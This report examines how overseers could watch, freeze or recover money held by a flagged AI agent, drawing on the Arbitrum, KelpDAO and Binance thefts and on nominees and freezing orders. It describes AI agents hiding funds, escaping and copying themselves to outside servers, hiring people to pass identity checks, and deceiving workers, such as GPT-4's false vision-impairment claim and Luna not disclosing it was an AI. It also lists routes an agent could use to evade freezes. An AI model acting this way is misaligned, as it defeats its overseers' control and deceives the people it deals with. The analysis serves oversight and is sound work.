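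The fork split Ethereum in two because some miners kept the old ledger going. Buterin (2016) told users in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that anyone who had owned ether before the fork now had coins on both networks. People who used both networks had to guard against replay attacks, in which someone copies a payment from one network and repeats it on the other. Fortune (2016) reported that critics complained about conflicts of interest and about the breach of the principle that "code is law", which holds that nobody should override what a program on the blockchain does, even to reverse a crime.

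A much smaller group made the decision on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. On 18 April 2026, attackers stole tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*. Shortly before midnight New York time on 20 April, Arbitrum's Security Council took 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from an address linked to the attackers.

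Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council temporarily replaced a contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. The new version could send a transaction as though it came from someone else's address. The council used it to transfer the ether to a new address, then restored the old contract. Only a vote by Arbitrum's governing community can release the ether.

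Nine of the council's 12 members can approve such an action, according to a reply in Arbitrum's forum. Most replies supported the rescue, but several people worried about the precedent. One pointed out that the council could use the same method to move anyone's money on Arbitrum, and others asked for published rules on when it may do so.

The overseers of one flagged agent have little reason to expect similar help. The thefts in both cases were public and very large. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reported that police gave Arbitrum information about the attacker's identity. An agent that earned $500,000 by selling translations has stolen nothing, so a council would have little reason to use emergency powers against it. Both interventions also depended on the money staying where it was. The DAO's rules held it in place for weeks, and the KelpDAO attackers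 left it on Arbitrum for two days. An agent could move its ether to Ethereum itself, where the council has no power to freeze it, or buy bitcoin.

### Do these coins make an agent unstoppable?

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates kinds of AI harm that ordinary money does not. They name three sources of harm:

- *Autonomy*: an agent that learns to avoid exchanges and other points of control can keep making payments that nobody can halt or reverse.
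- *Anonymity*: investigators may be unable to connect an address with the agent that uses it.
- *Automaticity*: a smart contract can guarantee payment, so suppliers and accomplices will work for an agent they have no reason to trust.

In the paper's main example, someone tells an agent to increase its holdings, and it launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Switching off the agent doesn't remove the contract, which can keep taking money from new victims.

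*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* argues that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous, contrary to a popular claim. It separates intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet lets an agent pay without waiting for a person's approval, but it adds neither kind of autonomy. The survey calls this automation, and a bank's software can offer it too.

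These positions conflict less than they seem to, and Ari Juels co-wrote the first work and was an editor of the second. The survey is right that overseers who control the servers can stop the agent from deciding to make another payment, but Marino and Juels are also right that this doesn't return money already sent or stop a contract already running.

The survey also warns of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", which nobody can shut down. Someone might build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape and copy itself to other machines. The survey cites tests in which models made working copies of themselves on the same computer. In other tests, models managed many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers but not the whole process, and they struggled most with identity checks. The survey also finds that these abilities are improving quickly. An agent with bitcoin could pay a person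 to pass the identity checks.

Marino and Juels accept exceptions to their argument, including exchanges, the reversal on Ethereum and contracts with built-in ways to stop them. They expect some critics to say these are just familiar blockchain crimes with a new culprit, and reply that agents can act on a larger scale, tend to make mistakes and may gather resources as a step towards some other goal. The Bitfinex case gives the critics some support, since people were already automating their transfers. Overseers can set a deadline without deciding whether the harm is new, but they need to know whether anyone can switch the agent off. Someone usually can if the agent runs on a company's own servers. Wu identifies the harder case, in which anonymous developers run an agent on decentralised infrastructure and there may be no company to ask.

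### When speed matters

Suppose an agent opens an exchange account on Monday, buys $500,000 of bitcoin on Wednesday and withdraws it to its own address on Friday. Until Wednesday, the bank can block the payment to the exchange. On Thursday, the exchange can refuse the withdrawal. On Friday evening, the operator may be able to find the key on its own server and move the coins back. If the agent then transfers them to an address whose key is only on a machine the operator can't enter, no one can freeze them on Saturday.

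The overseers should therefore act fastest between Monday and Friday, even though the agent may look more alarming on Saturday. Operators can reduce the danger that week by setting controls before an agent has any coins. They can restrict exchange withdrawals to approved addresses and use what the survey calls circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permission to pay when it spends unusually fast.

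Once only the agent can use the key, the size of its balance is no longer a reason to hurry, but new income still is, and spending can be too. Suppose the agent spends $2,000 in bitcoin each day, every dollar does $2 of damage, and the operator could end the spending by switching off its servers. Each extra day of watching then allows $4,000 of damage, and with the same value of information as before, the window is nine days. If the agent spends $5,000 a day, there is no window. If a copy of the agent is already spending the coins from a machine nobody can find, the overseers should concentrate on warning the businesses it pays.

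The harm an agent could do by continuing to run can matter more than the money it holds. If a copy on an outside server would do $1 million of damage, and the agent has a 1% chance each day of making one, each day of waiting adds $10,000 of expected damage, which is as much as the first day of watching is worth. The operator should then save the contents of the agent's servers, which may include the key, and switch the agent off immediately afterward. If the agent could escape during the save, the operator should disconnect the servers from the internet first.

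## The Binance theft of October 2026 as a test of freezing speed

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. They took stablecoins, bitcoin, ether and more than a hundred smaller tokens, most of them within about 20 minutes. The theft allows a direct comparison between coins that an issuer can freeze and coins that nobody can, because the same people held all of these assets on the same night and the same companies and authorities were trying to stop them. Much of the difference in what happened next therefore came from the assets themselves.

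The attackers do not seem to have needed a private key. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* quotes Binance as saying it had found no evidence that one had leaked. The tracing firm TRM Labs concluded that the attackers had instead got Binance's signing system to approve the transfers. An agent that can command its operator's signing service could likewise move funds without ever reading the key.

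### From the first transfer to the first freeze

Crypto Valley Journal (2026) reconstructed the night's events from the work of TRM and Elliptic, another tracing firm. The times below come from its account, except the last, which comes from Yeni Şafak's *Binance confirms record $6.3 bn crypto hack*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | The first money leaves, in XRP, a coin with its own network |
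| 20:10 | Transfers begin on Solana and another network |
| 20:20 | 18,270 bitcoin leave, worth $1.47 billion, and 612.7 million USDT leaves on Tron within two minutes |
| 20:24 | One transaction on Ethereum takes about $2.5 billion, including about 1.6 billion USDT |
| About 21:05 | Tether and Circle freeze the first addresses |
| 23:05 | A second wave of transfers begins on two smaller networks |
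| 00:10 | Binance cancels a permission that let the attackers keep emptying one of its wallets |
| About 00:30 | Binance announces that it has suspended withdrawals |

The first XRP transfer came 15 minutes before the bitcoin left. If Binance had shut down its signing system at 20:15, it would have kept the bitcoin and nearly all the stablecoins. Binance didn't need anyone's permission for the shutdown, but somebody had to notice the theft and be ready to act.

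Accounts of how long the freezes took differ, probably because they measure from different moments. Crypto Valley Journal reports about an hour from the first outflow. Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes of "the incident", according to The Paypers, which does not give a starting time. The attackers held little or no USDT until 20:20, so Tether may have counted from then, or from when someone alerted it. A freeze at 21:01, for example, would have come 56 minutes after the first outflow but only 37 minutes after the big Ethereum transfer. About an hour is the better figure for overseers learning from this case, since the first outflow was already visible.

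Binance took longer to cut off the attackers' access than the issuers took to start freezing funds. The attackers had a standing permission over one Ethereum wallet that let them take new deposits without further approval for nearly four hours, and they did so at least four times. TRM now advises exchanges to agree on and test, in advance, a procedure for cancelling such permissions. A company that lets an agent make payments needs one too, because even the fastest issuer can do little if nobody on duty at night knows how to withdraw the agent's access.

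### What the freezes caught

| Asset | Taken | Frozen | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | About $2.2 billion | $1.57 billion | Crypto Valley Journal; Tether |
| USDC | At least $823 million | More than $800 million | Crypto Valley Journal; Circle |
| Other stablecoins | No separate total | About $300 million | TRM's total, less Tether's and Circle's |
| Bitcoin | $1.47 billion | None | TRM; Elliptic |
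| Ether | 200,630 ether on Ethereum, roughly $450 million | 8,426 ether on Arbitrum, roughly $19 million | TRM |
| XRP | $296 million | None | TRM; Elliptic |
| Solana's SOL | $96 million | None | TRM; Elliptic |
| All assets, including other tokens | $6.36 billion | About $2.7 billion | TRM |

Arbitrum's Security Council, which had rescued part of the KelpDAO money in April, froze the ether on its network.

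Binance put the loss at about $6.3 billion and said its partners had frozen about $3 billion. The Block reported that Elliptic counted $6.43 billion taken and $2.85 billion frozen, 94% of it in stablecoins. The freezes caught between 42% and 48% of the money, depending on whose figures one uses. TRM estimated that about $2.4 billion was in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze. Elliptic's estimate of the money no issuer could freeze is higher, about $3.25 billion, because it includes XRP and other coins.

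Before the first freezes, the attackers converted about $786 million of the stolen stablecoins into coins that no issuer can block, according to Crypto Valley Journal. TRM says issuers froze another $2.67 billion in stablecoins, so the attackers moved about 23% of the roughly $3.5 billion in freezable money out of issuers' reach in roughly an hour.

The attackers exchanged $434 million of USDT for ether, accepting 12% to 26% less than the market price, which Elliptic takes as a sign that they cared more about speed than value. Three days after the theft, all 18,270 bitcoin were still in the 19 addresses that the FBI had listed. This broadly fits the argument for a deadline, which predicts that attackers will hurry to move assets that someone can freeze.

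Earlier thefts also suggest that how much can be frozen depends more on the type of asset than on the amount stolen. Nearly all the money stolen from Bybit was in ether, and only 3.84% of it was frozen two months later, according to MPost's *Bybit Reports Majority Of $1.4B In Stolen Funds Remain Traceable* (2025). After the Bitget theft, issuers froze less than 0.1% of the $388 million taken because most of it was in XRP and ether, according to The Block (2026). Even an issuer that responded instantly could have done little in either case.

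Circle normally waits for a legal instruction before freezing anything, but this time it froze its first addresses within about an hour. Financial Express' *Binance hack* quotes Circle's chief executive as saying that the company acted in coordination with law enforcement. An issuer that insists on official involvement can therefore move fast if officials are involved from the start, but few cases will get their attention as quickly as a $6 billion theft.

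### From a frozen balance to a returned one

On 31 October, the FBI and two other American agencies issued an alert asking exchanges, other services and the operators of blockchain nodes (the computers that check and pass on transactions) to block transactions tied to the theft. The alert listed 628 addresses, including one Solana address that held about $96 million. The attackers began converting that money the next day. A co-founder of one network that the FBI had named replied that its operators knew only what was already public, and did not say whether they would block the addresses.

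By coincidence, an error on the same network that weekend triggered an emergency pause, which stopped most trading for everyone, including the attackers. Meanwhile, the FBI's list was going out of date. Within about a week, the attackers had used more than 20,000 wallets, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026).

On 12 November, the US Justice Department announced that it had court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, as The Block's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2 billion from Binance hack* (2026) reported. The approval did not return any money to Binance. The government usually then files a forfeiture claim, and a judge decides who has a right to the money, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026).

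*Binance* (2026), an article on the German investment site aktiencheck.de, reports that the government filed a claim on 23 November for more than $1.1 billion in USDC. According to the article, Circle says it cannot transfer the frozen tokens to the government itself, but has proposed issuing an equal number of new ones if the court orders forfeiture. Circle might then do something close to Tether's reissue, but only at the end of a court case.

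On 18 November, a court in Abu Dhabi's financial centre issued a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion against the unidentified attackers. The order is designed for fast-moving money, according to Binance's statement in InfoCity's *Binance получила постановление суда ADGM для содействия возврату активов* (2026). Under the order, Binance can serve legal documents through the blockchain and keep updating a list of about 26,000 addresses, so that exchanges and issuers learn of new ones as the attackers use them.

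The order covers $6.5 billion, but that figure doesn't show how much Binance will get back. The order forbids the attackers to move assets held on exchanges, but it can't block transfers from wallets they control, as UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack* points out. The proceedings also involved 18 cryptocurrency companies, including Circle, that were not accused of wrongdoing. Their involvement was probably more useful to Binance than the ban on the attackers. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026), some companies want formal legal authority before they release frozen money. The court could provide that authority. Coin Insider's *Binance Reports $6.5B Worldwide Freezing Order* reports that Tether was not among the 18 and that Binance was dealing with it directly.

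The first confirmed return came on 1 December, 33 days after the theft. Someone with administrative control of the software behind USD1, a stablecoin issued by BitGo, moved $27.8 million of it out of the attackers' frozen wallet. Binance confirmed the next day that it had received money from BitGo, according to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. The $27.8 million matched a balance listed in the Abu Dhabi order, and the court had scheduled a hearing for 1 December on handing over frozen tokens. But Coin Insider's *$27.82M in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* notes that blockchain records don't establish whether the court had approved the transfer.

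The return amounted to about 1% of the frozen money. Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, said the company was taking steps to recover the rest but gave no timetable, according to CryptoPotato's *WLFI Returns 27.8M Frozen USD1 to Binance From Hacker Wallet* (2026). The aktiencheck.de article repeats a claim that Binance had recovered $32 million by 20 November. That seems inconsistent with Binance's description of the BitGo transfer as the start of its recoveries.

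The first freeze took about an hour, and the first return took nearly 800 hours. That delay matters a great deal to an operator that needs the money back, but hardly at all to overseers who only want to keep it away from an agent. Binance could wait because it covered the loss with $6.34 billion of company money and reserves. A small firm whose agent had sent away next month's wages might not survive a five-week wait.

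The attackers kept moving the coins that nobody had frozen. On 6 November, Elliptic found $3.11 billion in addresses linked to the theft, and on 20 November it found $2.35 billion. Lower prices probably explain part of the fall, since bitcoin lost about a quarter of its value between the theft and 3 December. Elliptic saw little evidence that the attackers had turned the coins into cash. This somewhat supports Denton's view that large sums are hard to use without regulated finance, though three weeks is a short test.

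### Applying the result to a flagged agent

An hour is probably close to the fastest response an agent's overseers can hope for. Binance is a famous company that was visibly losing billions of dollars, and it said the money was stolen and wanted it back. The earlier stablecoin example assumed that the faster issuer's freeze would take effect 64 minutes after an exit began, which is close to what happened here. Its 18-day window therefore depends on overseers getting one agent's $500,000 frozen about as quickly as Binance got a freeze after the largest theft on record. If the agent earned the money lawfully, the issuer may take days to respond, or may refuse.

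The attackers may also have been slower than an agent would be, because they had so much to sell. They had to find buyers for about $2 billion in USDT, and the discounts suggest that buyers were running short. An agent could sell $500,000 in a single trade at close to the market price. The attackers converted more than 1,500 times that amount before the first freeze, so an agent that moved as quickly would almost certainly get everything out, and the window in the original example would be zero. Using the 23% of stablecoins that escaped as the chance that an agent's exit beats the freeze would wrongly give a window of almost eight days.

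Few agents will be as well prepared as the Binance thieves. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and TRM agreed with high confidence. The FBI's alert did not disclose its evidence, and North Korea denied involvement. Binance described a months-long operation that began with a fake job interview, according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack*. An agent that has drifted into keeping its earnings in a stray wallet may have no plan for moving them. It may lose track of its balance, as Lobstar Wilde did, and leave its tokens where they are for weeks.

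Laundering at this speed did not require an advanced AI, though. Elliptic found that the attackers' main wallet on Tron paid out for 31 hours without pausing for longer than 46 minutes, whereas the laundering after the Bybit theft had followed human working hours. Elliptic saw no sign of an AI agent making decisions and concluded that people were in charge and used scripts for the repetitive work. Any agent that can write code could probably write such scripts, so overseers should not expect laundering to pause at night or on weekends.

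A rehearsal may be the best clue to how fast an agent could move. About four hours before the theft, the Binance attackers tested the final version of their program on a wallet, having tried the program on two others earlier that day. Nobody had reason to watch those wallets, but overseers already watch a flagged agent's known addresses. If they treat the agent's first small test swap as the start of an exit and request a freeze immediately, they might have hours instead of minutes to get it in place.

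## Assets held through people and companies

The Binance attackers moved hundreds of millions of dollars out of issuers' reach in only about an hour. A person who holds money for an agent has to read a message, decide whether to obey it and perhaps visit a bank, and that delay can give overseers longer to watch. But nobody can blacklist a person, so overseers have to identify the holder and then either persuade them to cooperate or ask a court to compel them, and either may take days.

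### Four kinds of holder

An agent may use an account that belongs to the company or person running it. Overseers then know whom to ask, but the account's owner may have trouble recovering a payment the agent has already made. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* cites unnamed bank sources who claim that customers' agents have exceeded their instructions. It adds that a bank probably would not refund a customer who gave an agent the login, because the law would treat the payment as voluntary. The customer would have to pursue whoever received the money.

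If an agent pays a contract designer $5,000, of which $1,500 is for a finished logo and $3,500 is an advance for later work, overseers have a realistic chance of recovering only the advance.

A *nominee* holds an asset in their own name for somebody else. An agent could ask a freelancer to open a bank account, keep $50,000 in it and make payments on request, and the bank would see the freelancer as an ordinary customer.

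An agent can also work through a company, which owns its own assets, or through a trust, whose trustee owns the assets and must use them as the trust deed directs. The director or trustee may approve whatever the agent proposes. The foundation for the bot Truth Terminal's tokens is a related arrangement, although Andy Ayrey set it up, not the bot.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that an agent cannot be held legally responsible under existing US law, so a court has to address its orders to a person or a company. The court always has someone to order when an intermediary holds the agent's assets, but nobody can obey an order to hand over bitcoin if only the agent has the key.

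### Agents that already hire people

The clearest example is a shop in San Francisco, where the startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and left an AI agent called Luna to run the business. Blooloop reports that Luna posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff. It also found painters on Yelp, told them by phone what to do and paid them. The two full-time workers are easy to trace because Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). The painters are closer to the problem overseers face, because the agent found and paid them itself.

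Luna disclosed that it was an AI when someone asked directly, according to Andon's account in Good Morning America, but often did not mention it first. RetailWire quotes Luna as saying it left this out of a job listing because "it would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". In a 2023 test described in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, that earlier model asked a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it falsely claimed to have a vision impairment.

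Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an incident database, attributes the attempt to system errors. It wasn't deliberate, but an agent that can contact workers in any country may pick one whom no local court can reach.

Human helpers can also notice when an agent behaves oddly. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm with another agent, Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen has no stove. The baristas began displaying its odd purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Overseers may learn more from talking to an agent's helpers for an afternoon than from reading a week of payment records.

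Agents can find helpers on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. They search for people by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay once it is done, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The platform claims over 787,000 profiles. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* lists tasks that include making purchases and signing or submitting documents, both of which a nominee would do. Workers usually receive stablecoins at a wallet address.

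Demand looks much smaller than supply. Semafor reported just over 11,000 job ads, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. It also described an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, a WIRED reporter who offered himself for hire earned nothing in two days and found only tasks advertising AI startups. Mehta (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analysed 303 of the site's paid tasks and compared the danger to that of services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, except that the site's workers can also act in the physical world.

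Qazinform doubts how independent the agents that hire people are, because people often seem to be setting up or testing the tasks. Such involvement would help overseers. JURIST notes that a company or developer usually connects the agent to the platform, so the platform should have a record of who did. RentAHuman also says it holds payments in escrow until the job is finished. Until then, overseers can ask the platform to stop a payment without first finding the worker.

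#### Companies that an agent sets up

The banking startup Meow announced a service in April 2026 that lets an agent form a company, get a tax number, open a business account and send payments after a single typed instruction, the Miami Herald reports. But a human still had to sign off on the verification documents, according to Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), an investor's account of trying the service.

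The developer of a project called ClawBank claims that its agent, Manfred, was the first to form its own corporation. The claim rests on the developer's word, and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports it cautiously. JBizNews places the company in Ohio. An application for an American employer tax number has to name an individual as the "responsible party", so a company like this normally has a person's name in its tax file, however much the agent did by itself. That file is confidential, so overseers would need an authority with the power to see it.

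The person named may do nothing. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), a technology executive and Delaware's Secretary of State, recall Nay's earlier argument that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an agent from running a company with no human in charge. Overseers could still serve a court order on such a company, but it might have nobody who can carry it out.

#### Helpers who know and helpers who don't

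A bookkeeper who thinks her client is a busy importer may stop working for it as soon as overseers show her that it is an AI agent using money it was not supposed to have. Until then she has no reason to be suspicious or to hurry, so overseers can watch the agent for longer. Telling her is risky, because she may write to the agent for an explanation and so alert it.

A helper who knows that the client is an AI hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, since everybody on RentAHuman expects to work for agents. Wrongdoing depends on whether the helper also knows that the agent is hiding the money from its operator or from people it owes. A helper who does know that may have agreed to send the money elsewhere at the first sign of trouble, and overseers should assume such an agreement when they estimate exit time.

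### Ordering a person not to move the money

An English court can make a *freezing order*, which forbids someone to dispose of their assets or deal with them. The lawyers Ziegler and Lohano explain that its purpose is to ensure something is left to pay a judgment if the applicant wins. The order works by threatening the person, who is in contempt of court if they disobey and can go to prison for up to two years. It does not lock the asset, but a bank that knows of the order must not help the customer break it.

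The Court of Appeal's *Isabel dos Santos v Unitel* (2024) sets out what an applicant for a freezing order must show. Unitel, an Angolan phone company, was suing its founder over unpaid loans to a company she controlled. It had to show that it had a good arguable case, that there was a real risk she would leave a judgment unpaid by disposing of assets without justification, and that an order would be just and convenient. The judges confirmed that a good arguable case must be "more than barely capable of serious argument" but need not have a better than even chance of winning. Courts in Singapore and Hong Kong use the same standard, while most Canadian provinces require a stronger case. The law firm Stephenson Harwood adds that the applicant must show there are assets to freeze.

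This standard suits overseers who are still investigating, since they can apply before they are sure. But it applies to the strength of a legal claim, so overseers who are 90% certain that an agent is dangerous cannot get an order if they have no claim against anyone.

Applicants often ask for the order without notice, so the holder learns of it only once it binds them. A judge can hear an urgent application the same day. In return, the applicant must tell the judge about facts that help the holder, who can challenge the order at a second hearing soon afterwards. Unitel gave notice, and got its order in December 2023, more than 14 months after applying in October 2022. This delay is a poor guide to urgent cases, because the two sides had agreed to postpone the hearing and other courts had already frozen some of dos Santos's assets.

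English courts can freeze assets in a nominee's name, even if the nominee owes the applicant nothing, when there is good reason to think the assets really belong to the person the applicant is suing. They can also make orders against unidentified people, as the Abu Dhabi court did after the Binance theft, though the threat of prison does little to deter someone who can't be found.

The order usually requires the holder to list their assets and say where they are, and a false answer is also contempt. An English court can require an innocent third party that has become mixed up in wrongdoing to reveal what it knows, which could include a freelance platform's record of who received an agent's payments. A judge can temporarily forbid the platform to tell its user about the disclosure. Such disclosure can reveal a chain of holders within days, while watching payments might take months.

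Freezing orders can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In the same case, Lord Justice Popplewell accepted that they can operate harshly, and thought judges should address this through exceptions to the order and the applicant's promise to pay for any damage. The exceptions normally cover living costs and ordinary business payments, so some of the money keeps leaving. A commentary on Mondaq warns that applicants who obtain an order wrongfully may face large damages claims. In the earlier model, the agent's business bore the $125,000 of damage from a mistaken freeze, but under a freezing order the overseers may have to pay for such damage themselves.

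American federal courts are less willing to freeze assets. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a federal judge cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets before judgment merely to secure a claim for money. Claimants can still use state procedures for attaching property, or argue that the particular money is theirs. Overseers should find out which court could issue an order, and what that court would require, before they need one.

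### Reversing a transfer

If the holder received the money from somebody who could not pay their debts, a court may be able to take it back. American law has two main sets of rules for this. Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code covers transfers made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing. The Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, which most states have adopted in its current or an earlier version, generally allows four years, although some states set a different limit.

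Under either, a claimant can win by proving that the debtor meant to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. A claimant can also win without proving bad intent, by showing that the debtor got less than reasonably equivalent value and was in financial trouble, for instance because it was insolvent or the transfer made it so.

Suppose a company run on an agent's instructions owes its suppliers more than it owns. In March 2026 it pays a nominee $100,000 for advertising work worth $10,000. If the company files for bankruptcy in February 2028, the trustee who collects its assets can challenge the payment under the Bankruptcy Code, which covers transfers made in the two years before the filing. If it files in June 2028, the payment is too old for that rule, but the trustee can usually rely on the state's four-year rule as long as an unpaid creditor could have done so. The trustee generally has two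 years after the filing to sue. A nominee who acted honestly keeps $10,000 for the work and returns $90,000.

Intent is harder to prove when an agent made the decision, and it is unsettled whether a program's goal can count as the intent of the company that used it. Judges look instead for outward signs, such as secrecy or a debtor who keeps control of property after giving it away. A message in which the agent tells the nominee how to spend "her" money is one such sign, and overseers are likely to find such a message only by watching the agent.

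Both sets of rules protect creditors, which limits their use against a flagged agent. If a financially healthy company's agent has sent $80,000 to an accomplice, the company can't use these rules to recover the money, because it is not its own creditor. It has to sue the accomplice directly, on the ground that the agent had no authority to give the money away.

English judges faced a comparable claim in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). A partner in a law firm had taken money from the firm's client account and lost much of it at a casino that knew nothing of the theft. The casino had given nothing of legal value for the bets, so the House of Lords let the firm recover money from it, but only up to the casino's net winnings. A recipient who has already paid money out in good faith may therefore owe less than they received.

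### When a claim fails

Honest sellers can usually keep what they were paid. If the nominee spends $40,000 of the money on a car, a dealer who charged a fair price and suspected nothing keeps the $40,000. The claimant can pursue the nominee for the car, which may be worth $32,000 a year later. The Bankruptcy Code also protects a later buyer who paid value in good faith and did not know the original transfer could be undone.

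Wages for finished work are similar. Luna's painters gave full value for their pay, so it would make no difference if Luna had turned out to be hoarding the shop's takings. Much of what an agent spends on people therefore can't be recovered once they have done the job, and overseers who object to the work have to stop it beforehand.

A holder abroad can more easily ignore an English or American order if they have no property in the country that issued it and never plan to visit. The claimant can ask a court where the holder lives to enforce the order or issue its own, but that means hiring new lawyers, following another set of rules and giving the holder more time to move the money. This may be worth trying to recover $500,000, but almost certainly not to recover $5,000 from each of 20 workers in 20 countries.

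The hardest case is one with no victim. Suppose a nominee holds the $200,000 from the earlier translation example and wants to keep it. The operator could claim the earnings in court, arguing that its agent did the work on the operator's servers and cannot own money itself. Courts have little experience of such arguments about AI agents, and this one is weaker if the customers' contracts were with a company in the nominee's name. A safety institute or a worried payment firm would have no claim.

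### Finding out who owns a company

Ownership registers should help overseers identify the person behind a company. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies in the United States to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the country, so an Ohio company like Manfred's does not have to report. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still do, and they need not name American owners.

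The exemption matters less to a private operator than to the police, because the register was never open to the public. Investigators now have to ask the company's bank, which checks its customers' identities, or the agent that receives the company's legal papers. Each request takes time, and whoever receives it could tell the company.

Anyone can search Britain's register of people who control more than 25% of a company, and a search takes a few minutes. Britain has been introducing identity checks for these people since November 2025. The European Union's highest court ended general public access to similar registers in 2022, so private overseers there usually have to show a legitimate interest to search them.

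An accurate register can still leave out the agent, since no AI can be a registered owner. The entry may instead name a student who agreed, for $200, to be the sole shareholder. That entry is still useful, because the overseers already know about the agent and need a person who can answer questions and obey an order.

### When to stop looking for more holders

Waiting to undo a transfer can be risky even when the law allows years to bring a claim, because the money can disappear long before the deadline. A nominee holding $50,000 may use it to pay off debts or lend it to a brother, and a claimant who wins in court four years later may then collect nothing.

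The same $500,000 example shows roughly how long overseers can leave money with a nominee they have identified. Assume nominees take two weeks on average to move the money after the first visible step, though many are quicker, and the overseers need three days to notice, get an order and serve it. The nominee then moves the money before the order is served about 19% of the time, and the window is nine and a half days. If lawyers have drafted the application in advance and the whole response takes one day, the window is about 20 days. If the nominee sends the money on by instant payment whenever the agent asks, there is no window.

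Later lawsuits add little time. With the three-day response, a 30% chance of eventually recovering everything would lengthen the window from nine and a half days to 13, before legal fees. If the nominee spent $500 of the money each day and none of it could be recovered, each day of waiting would add $1,000 of damage, because in the example every dollar lost does $2 of damage. The nine-and-a-half-day window would then shrink to about seven days.

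The bookkeeper may hand over every message within an hour, which is evidence that overseers couldn't get from a blockchain address. But a helper may stay loyal to the agent because they depend on the income or believe its claim that its operator is mistreating it. Strangers sent tokens to Truth Terminal because they enjoyed its posts, and some admirers of a future agent might hide money for it out of sympathy. Overseers should look for signs of such loyalty before they approach anyone, and have a court application ready in case the conversation goes badly.

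Overseers have more reason to keep watching an agent when they don't yet know who has the money. Waiting doesn't lose them a chance to freeze it, because they have nobody to serve with an order, and they will find a name by watching. An agent that pays its helpers every Friday may reveal four more of them this week. Overseers can cap the payments to limit the money lost, and keep copies of the agent's messages in case it deletes them.

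In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that can help judge when the search is nearly over. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new as the share of observations so far that were of things seen only once. If an agent has made 20 payments to seven people, and three of those people received only one payment each, the chance that the next payment goes to someone the agent hasn't paid before is about 3 in 20.

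Suppose the agent makes one payment a day, and each new holder that overseers discover lets them prevent $10,000 of damage. Another day of watching is then worth about $1,500. With an application ready, leaving the $500,000 with the known nominee for that day costs about $1,400, so continuing to watch is barely worthwhile. If an order would take three days, the cost is about $3,900 and the overseers should act now. The estimate assumes that the agent keeps paying people in the same pattern, but an agent might deal with its most important holder only once.

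Some events should end the search whatever the estimate, such as a nominee booking a one-way flight, starting to withdraw cash or applying to dissolve the company. The overseers will then probably never have a complete list, so they should get an order against the people they can name while those people still have the money.

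## Choosing between watching, restricting and freezing when holdings are mixed

Overseers of an agent with several kinds of holdings need one plan for all of them, because acting on one may change what the agent does with the rest. For example, a court order against a nominee does not freeze the agent's bank balance or stablecoins, and the agent may hear of the order and start moving them. The plan can still treat each holding differently.

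### The procedure

Overseers can work through six steps:

1. List every known holding with its value, and write down who controls it: whose name is on the account, who has the private key and who might have a copy.
2. For each holding, name the person or institution that would carry out a freeze, and get them to confirm that they have the authority and would use it.
3. Rehearse the freeze and time it, from the first alert to the moment when a payment would fail.
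4. Estimate the exit time for the fastest route open to the agent.
5. Calculate what another day of watching would cost for each holding, using the earlier formula, and add up the results.
6. Compare the total with what a day of watching is worth, then choose whether to watch, watch with a freeze prepared, restrict conversion or freeze.

Investigators who plan an arrest already make lists like this. The *Asset Recovery Handbook*, a guide to confiscating the proceeds of corruption, gives the example of an official whose assets the authorities considered one by one beforehand. They restrained his house, with a note on the title to warn buyers and lenders, but let his family stay in it. An agent's overseers can also choose a different measure for each asset, since one that suits the $20,000 a contractor is holding may be wrong for the account that pays wages.

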